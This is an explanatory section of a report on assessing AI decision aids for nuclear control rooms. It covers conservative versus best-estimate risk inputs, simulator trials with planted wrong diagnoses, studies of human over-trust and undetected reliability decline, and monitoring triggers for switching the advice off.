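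The tenfold drop is better treated as an upper limit on the bias than as a measurement of it. One relaxed assumption, that crews err no more often during a fire than in other events, cut the calculated risk by 46 per cent at one plant and 13 per cent at the other two. Smoke and false signals must make some tasks harder, so the true correction is smaller. The cautious method was also optimistic in halving the probability of certain electrical faults in circuits with their own transformer, a reduction that later tests did not support.

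Setting b to 1 everywhere is suitable for deciding whether to accept a system, but it can mislead an assessor in the same way about what to improve. Suppose the earlier system gives a wrong diagnosis on 1 per cent of occasions and no warning on another 3 per cent. With b = 1 for both, missing warnings appear to cause three-quarters of the failures, and the utility would put its effort there. But if crews fail 80 per cent of the time after a wrong diagnosis and 20 per cent after a missing warning, wrong diagnoses cause more than half of the failures.

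### Whether to be pessimistic at all

In *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, sorted the ways of treating uncertainty into six levels. Level 0 only identifies a hazard. Level 1 uses the worst case, level 2 a plausible upper bound, and level 3 best estimates. Level 4 gives a full probability distribution of outcomes, and level 5 also shows how much experts disagree about that distribution. Setting b = 1 belongs to level 1, and using an upper limit on q from tests belongs to level 2.

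Each level of analysis takes more work than the one below, so an assessor has to decide when to move up. Guidelines summarised in *Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis* allow an analyst to stop at a conservative screen if the risk is clearly below the level of concern, or if the remedy is cheap. They suggest a probabilistic analysis when conservative inputs give a result above that level. An assessor of an advisory system would follow much the same rule by treating a failed screen as a reason to refine the analysis.

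Aven (2016), in *On the use of conservatism in risk assessments*, goes further and recommends avoiding conservatism altogether. Aven argues that analysts should use their best judgements, because only these allow meaningful comparisons between options, and should then test how sensitive the result is and state how strong the knowledge behind it is. This objection applies fully to net benefit because net benefit is a comparison, and inflating the unaided error rate, h, distorts it in the way Aven warns about.

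Jamali proposes using the mean instead, which rises as an input becomes more uncertain. In the control room example, h = 0.03 and a = 0.015. Suppose the assessor's mean for q is 2 per cent, and the assessor considers every value of b from 0.3 to 1 equally likely, so its mean is 0.65. If the uncertainties in q and b are independent, the expected error rate with the system is 0.98 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.65, or about 0.028. The system passes, whereas it failed on the pessimistic values with an error rate of 0.054.

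But the pass depends on assuming a mean of 0.65 for b. The system would fail if the mean were above about 0.77. Nobody has measured b in a control room, so a supplier could sincerely estimate a mean below that threshold and a sceptic one above it. Under a rule of best judgement, whoever chooses the number would then decide the verdict. Small favourable choices also multiply. An analyst who halves each of three inputs gets a result one-eighth of what it should be.

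The strongest reason to keep cautious values is therefore that the people proposing to relax them have an interest in the outcome. In the fire study, for example, Saunders and Burns worked for ERIN Engineering and Research, and one of their relaxed assumptions used a method for electrical cabinets that the company had developed and the NRC had declined to endorse. That method cut the calculated risk at one plant by 65 per cent. The method may be right, but a regulator has reason to want more than the developer's judgement. A National Academies committee on risk assessment noted that the most conservative assumptions may be appropriate where the science does not settle the choice.

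Cautious default estimates tend to be revised downward. When the US Environmental Protection Agency began to re-examine its risk figures for chemicals in the 1980s, every proposed revision lowered them, generally by a factor of about ten, according to Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*. These were probably chemicals whose figures someone already had reason to dispute, so the factor may not apply to others.

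For advisory systems, Aven's method is suited to helping the assessor understand the problem, and b = 1 is suited to deciding whether to accept the system. The utility and the supplier are best able to pay for a simulator trial. A default of 1 gives them a reason to run one, whereas a default of 0.65 that already lets the system pass does not. The assessment should report both results so that decision-makers can see how much the verdict depends on caution.

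It should also say what each margin is for. The Safety Directors Forum warns that people sometimes cite the same conservatism in answer to one new problem after another, until it no longer covers them all. A utility could make this mistake by saying that b = 1 leaves room for a software update, then for a new alarm display, and then for a cut in staffing.

### Choosing what to measure

To choose the next measurement, the assessor replaces one pessimistic value at a time with the best value that a study could realistically establish. If the verdict stays the same, that study is not worth running yet. If several studies could change the verdict, the assessor compares their costs and how likely each is to be conclusive. In the worked example with h at 0.03, the most practical choice was to show that b is below its break-even value of 0.39.

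Before commissioning anything, the assessor should ask whoever supplied the pessimistic value how much work went into it. In an example from the Safety Directors Forum, specialists could not prove after four weeks that overheated packages in a store would not release radioactive material. The safety team assumed a release and spent several more weeks on the consequences, which called for an extra fan, a separate power supply and strict new instructions. When someone went back to the specialists, they learned that the specialists had put little effort into the question and had not modelled heat conduction. A fuller calculation ruled out any reasonable prospect of a release. The figure for q may also be pessimistic because little work went into it. For example, the supplier may have run only a hundred test cases because nobody asked for more.

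### A simulator study with planted errors

Researchers can estimate b by deliberately giving crews wrong advice and counting how often the crews fail. Suppose 25 licensed crews each face one confusing tube leak while the screen shows a convincing but wrong diagnosis, and 5 of them fail to identify the leak in time. The observed failure rate is 20 per cent, and the 95 per cent upper limit on b is about 0.38, just below the break-even value. With a sixth failure, the limit would be 0.42 and the system would not pass.

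The crew is the unit of analysis because its members reach one diagnosis together. If each crew has four members, counting operators instead would give 20 failures among 100 and a limit of 0.28, but this would wrongly treat a mistake that four people made together as four separate pieces of evidence.

The assessor should also calculate beforehand how likely the study is to succeed. In the table, a study of 25 crews passes with 5 or fewer failures, and a study of 40 crews passes with 10 or fewer.

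| True value of b | Chance of passing with 25 crews | Chance of passing with 40 crews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | Over 99% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 4% |

A system with b = 0.3 would help crews in this example, but it would fail the smaller study four times out of five. A utility that expects b to be near 0.3 should improve the training or the display before paying for a trial.

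The wrong diagnoses should be mistakes the model made in testing, chosen from situations where wrong advice would look right. An instructor who invents errors may make them too crude, or so misleading that no real system would produce them. Different crews should get different errors, because a result from a single wrong diagnosis applies only to that diagnosis.

Crews behave differently in a simulator because they know something is about to go wrong, and if the consent form mentions AI mistakes, they will look for those too. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that such a warning makes people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. A study that announces its purpose will therefore probably underestimate b. A plant can avoid this by inserting the error into a regular training session, with consent in advance to unspecified equipment faults and a full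 explanation afterwards.

The rarity of wrong advice is harder to reproduce in a trial. If a crew sees ten events in a session and the advice is wrong in one, the error rate is 10 per cent. To match a system that errs 1 per cent of the time, each crew would need about 100 events, which would take 33 hours at 20 minutes each. It is better to let crews use the system for several months on ordinary training exercises and then plant one error. Even that cannot measure how they will behave after five years, so the value from the trial needs to be updated over time.

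### Joint Activity Testing

A planted-error study measures how crews cope with advice that is clearly wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University have developed a broader method, Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform as the AI's output goes from good to mediocre to bad. They have used it since 2020 and published their largest study in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025.

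In that study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), they rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high ratings for emergencies and low ratings for the rest. They worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, and with both the prediction and the notes.

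Morey, Rayo and Woods report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. The percentages are changes in how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. If unaided participants rated emergencies 3 points higher than other cases on average, a loss of 100 per cent would mean they rated both the same, and a loss of 120 per cent would mean they rated emergencies 0.6 points lower.

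The notes made little difference, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. The algorithm also performed poorly on some routine cases that participants found easy without AI, and its wrong predictions misled them on those cases. An assessor could therefore set b much too low by assuming that crews will catch the AI's mistakes on events they handle well alone.

These results do not give a value for b, because participants rated their concern rather than making decisions, and the researchers did not count failures. Most participants were undergraduates reading past records. The losses also look worse than they would be in average use. If every case were at one extreme or the other, misleading predictions would have to make up about 31 to 41 per cent of cases to cancel the gains from accurate ones, based on the reported figures. Morey, Rayo and Woods would object to using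 an average, because a few severe failures can matter more than many small gains. They recommend reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails.

For a control room, the assessor could sort the model's test errors by how closely they fit the instrument readings and measure b for each group. That would show whether the crews' checking worsens gradually or suddenly as the errors become more convincing. Measuring each group separately would need several times as many crews. Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that their method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone, and most of their earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants.

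They also warn against simply patching each fault that a test reveals, since any test will miss some faults and a patch can add new ones. They would put more effort into helping people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted, which in the terms used here means lowering b as well as q.

### Introducing the system in stages

Even a well-designed trial can give the wrong result. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety assessments were badly wrong, and argue that risk estimates should allow for such errors more explicitly. This is another reason to introduce a system in stages, as the NRC recommends when the uncertainty is greater.

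Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, which other researchers developed for driverless cars. The operator begins with little exposure, and a conservative calculation shows how likely the cars are to get through a limited period without failure. Each period without failure justifies somewhat more exposure in the next. The method works for cars because a fleet meets thousands of situations a day. If each of a hundred reactors had the confusing tube leak once in 500 years, the whole group would have one only every five years, so a plant cannot build up its case for rare emergencies this way.

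A plant can still learn about q before any crew relies on the advice. First, the system can run on live data while engineers check its diagnoses of ordinary disturbances, with its screen hidden from the operators so that they cannot over-trust it. This measures the AI error rate on real signals. Next, crews use the system only in the simulator, which provides the evidence for b. After that, one plant can switch it on for one kind of event.

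The plant should log every suggestion in a form that assessors can use later. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the log for a car's safety monitor records the software version, the operating conditions and the inputs at the time of each decision. If the monitor intervened, engineers can replay the recorded inputs in a simulation to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. A nuclear plant could do the same by feeding the recorded alarms into its simulator, although the estimate would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

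### Whether people notice when advice gets worse

An AI's reliability can fall without any visible sign, for example because a supplier has changed the model or a sensor has drifted. In a 2026 experiment at Tsinghua University, 60 people inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, they spent at least 60 trials learning how reliable the aid was. They then worked through another 100, checking each of its answers and pressing a button if they thought it had become less reliable. The aid's reliability started at 75 or 90 per cent, and then either stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points.

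The participants reported larger drops in reliability sooner and more accurately. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed the data to find how large a drop had to be for a participant to have a 50 per cent chance of reporting a decline by a given point.

| Trials so far | Drop needed, starting from 75% | Drop needed, starting from 90% |
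|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The values above 10 points are extrapolations. After 100 trials, people seem to need a larger drop before they report a decline when the aid starts out better, which fits the idea that a good record makes users dismiss early errors as chance. But the fitted curves also predict that a typical participant would report a decline 31 per cent of the time when a 75 per cent aid had not changed, compared with 9 per cent for a 90 per cent aid. Part of the apparent sensitivity to declines in the weaker aid is therefore a greater readiness to report one, whether or not it happened. For a drop of 10 points, the predicted reporting rates are over 90 per cent for both aids.

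The experiment made detection much easier than it would be in a plant. Tan and colleagues' participants knew that the aid might get worse, checked every answer and saw 100 in a row. A control room crew would do none of this, and the change that matters could be far smaller. If an AI goes from 99 to 98 per cent correct, q doubles, but the crew sees only one more error in every hundred suggestions. Even with a perfect record of right and wrong answers, it would take about 900 suggestions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. An assessor should therefore give no credit for crews noticing a gradual decline.

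Asking operators whether the system still helps is no substitute for measuring it. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

### Monitoring and triggers

Stein proposes that regulators who use AI to review safety documents monitor the reviewers as well as the software. Most of the proposals also apply to other advisory systems. An organisation would track how often reviewers accept or change the AI's recommendations, how often and how well they document disagreements, how thoroughly they check, and how many deliberately inserted errors they find in blind tests. If reviewers start to change fewer recommendations or find fewer inserted errors, Stein regards this as a possible early sign of growing over-trust, which ordinary measures of the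 AI's accuracy would not reveal.

The acceptance rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because it rises both when the AI improves and when people stop checking. It also changes little when operators miss more errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 of 1,000 suggestions, and operators reject 7 of those along with 20 correct ones. If they stop catching errors altogether, rejections fall from 27 to 20, and the acceptance rate rises only from 97.3 to 98 per cent.

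Inserted errors measure over-trust much more directly. A regulator can insert them in a document review and correct them before anyone acts on the result. A plant cannot safely do that on a live control room screen, so it should insert them in simulator training instead. Suppose 20 crews from several plants each receive one inserted error a year, and the original trial found b to be 0.2. If the plants reopen the assessment whenever 8 or more crews fail, they will do so needlessly in about 3 per cent of years. They will catch a rise in b to 0.4 in 58 per cent of years and a rise to 0.5 in 87 per cent, but a smaller rise could go unnoticed for a long time.

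Stein also recommends regular exercises without the AI to maintain people's skills. At a plant, these exercises would show whether crews could still cope if the system failed. Stein adds that independent auditors should examine the whole process, including whether the records of disagreement have become a formality.

A plant could combine these measures into a short list of triggers, which it should fix before the system goes into use.

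| What the plant tracks | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in simulator training | 8 or more of 20 crews fail in a year | Set b back to 1 and repeat the trial |
| Stored test cases, rerun every week | The system repeatedly fails a case it used to get right | Switch the screen off and retest the system |
| Acceptance rate in routine use | It rises although the model's test results have not improved | Bring the next planted errors forward |
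| Exercises without the AI | Crews fail more often than before the system arrived | Add practice without it, and keep the original h in the comparison |

Engineers can detect a changed model within days by rerunning the stored cases and checking for altered answers. Because the stored inputs never change, this test cannot detect a drifting sensor, so engineers also need to compare the live readings with independent instruments.

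The utility should accept in advance that setting b back to 1 may mean switching the advice off. In the worked example with h at 0.03, the error rate with the system would go back up from 0.026 to 0.054, which is above the rate for unaided crews, and the plant would have to keep the advice off until a new trial supported a lower value of b.
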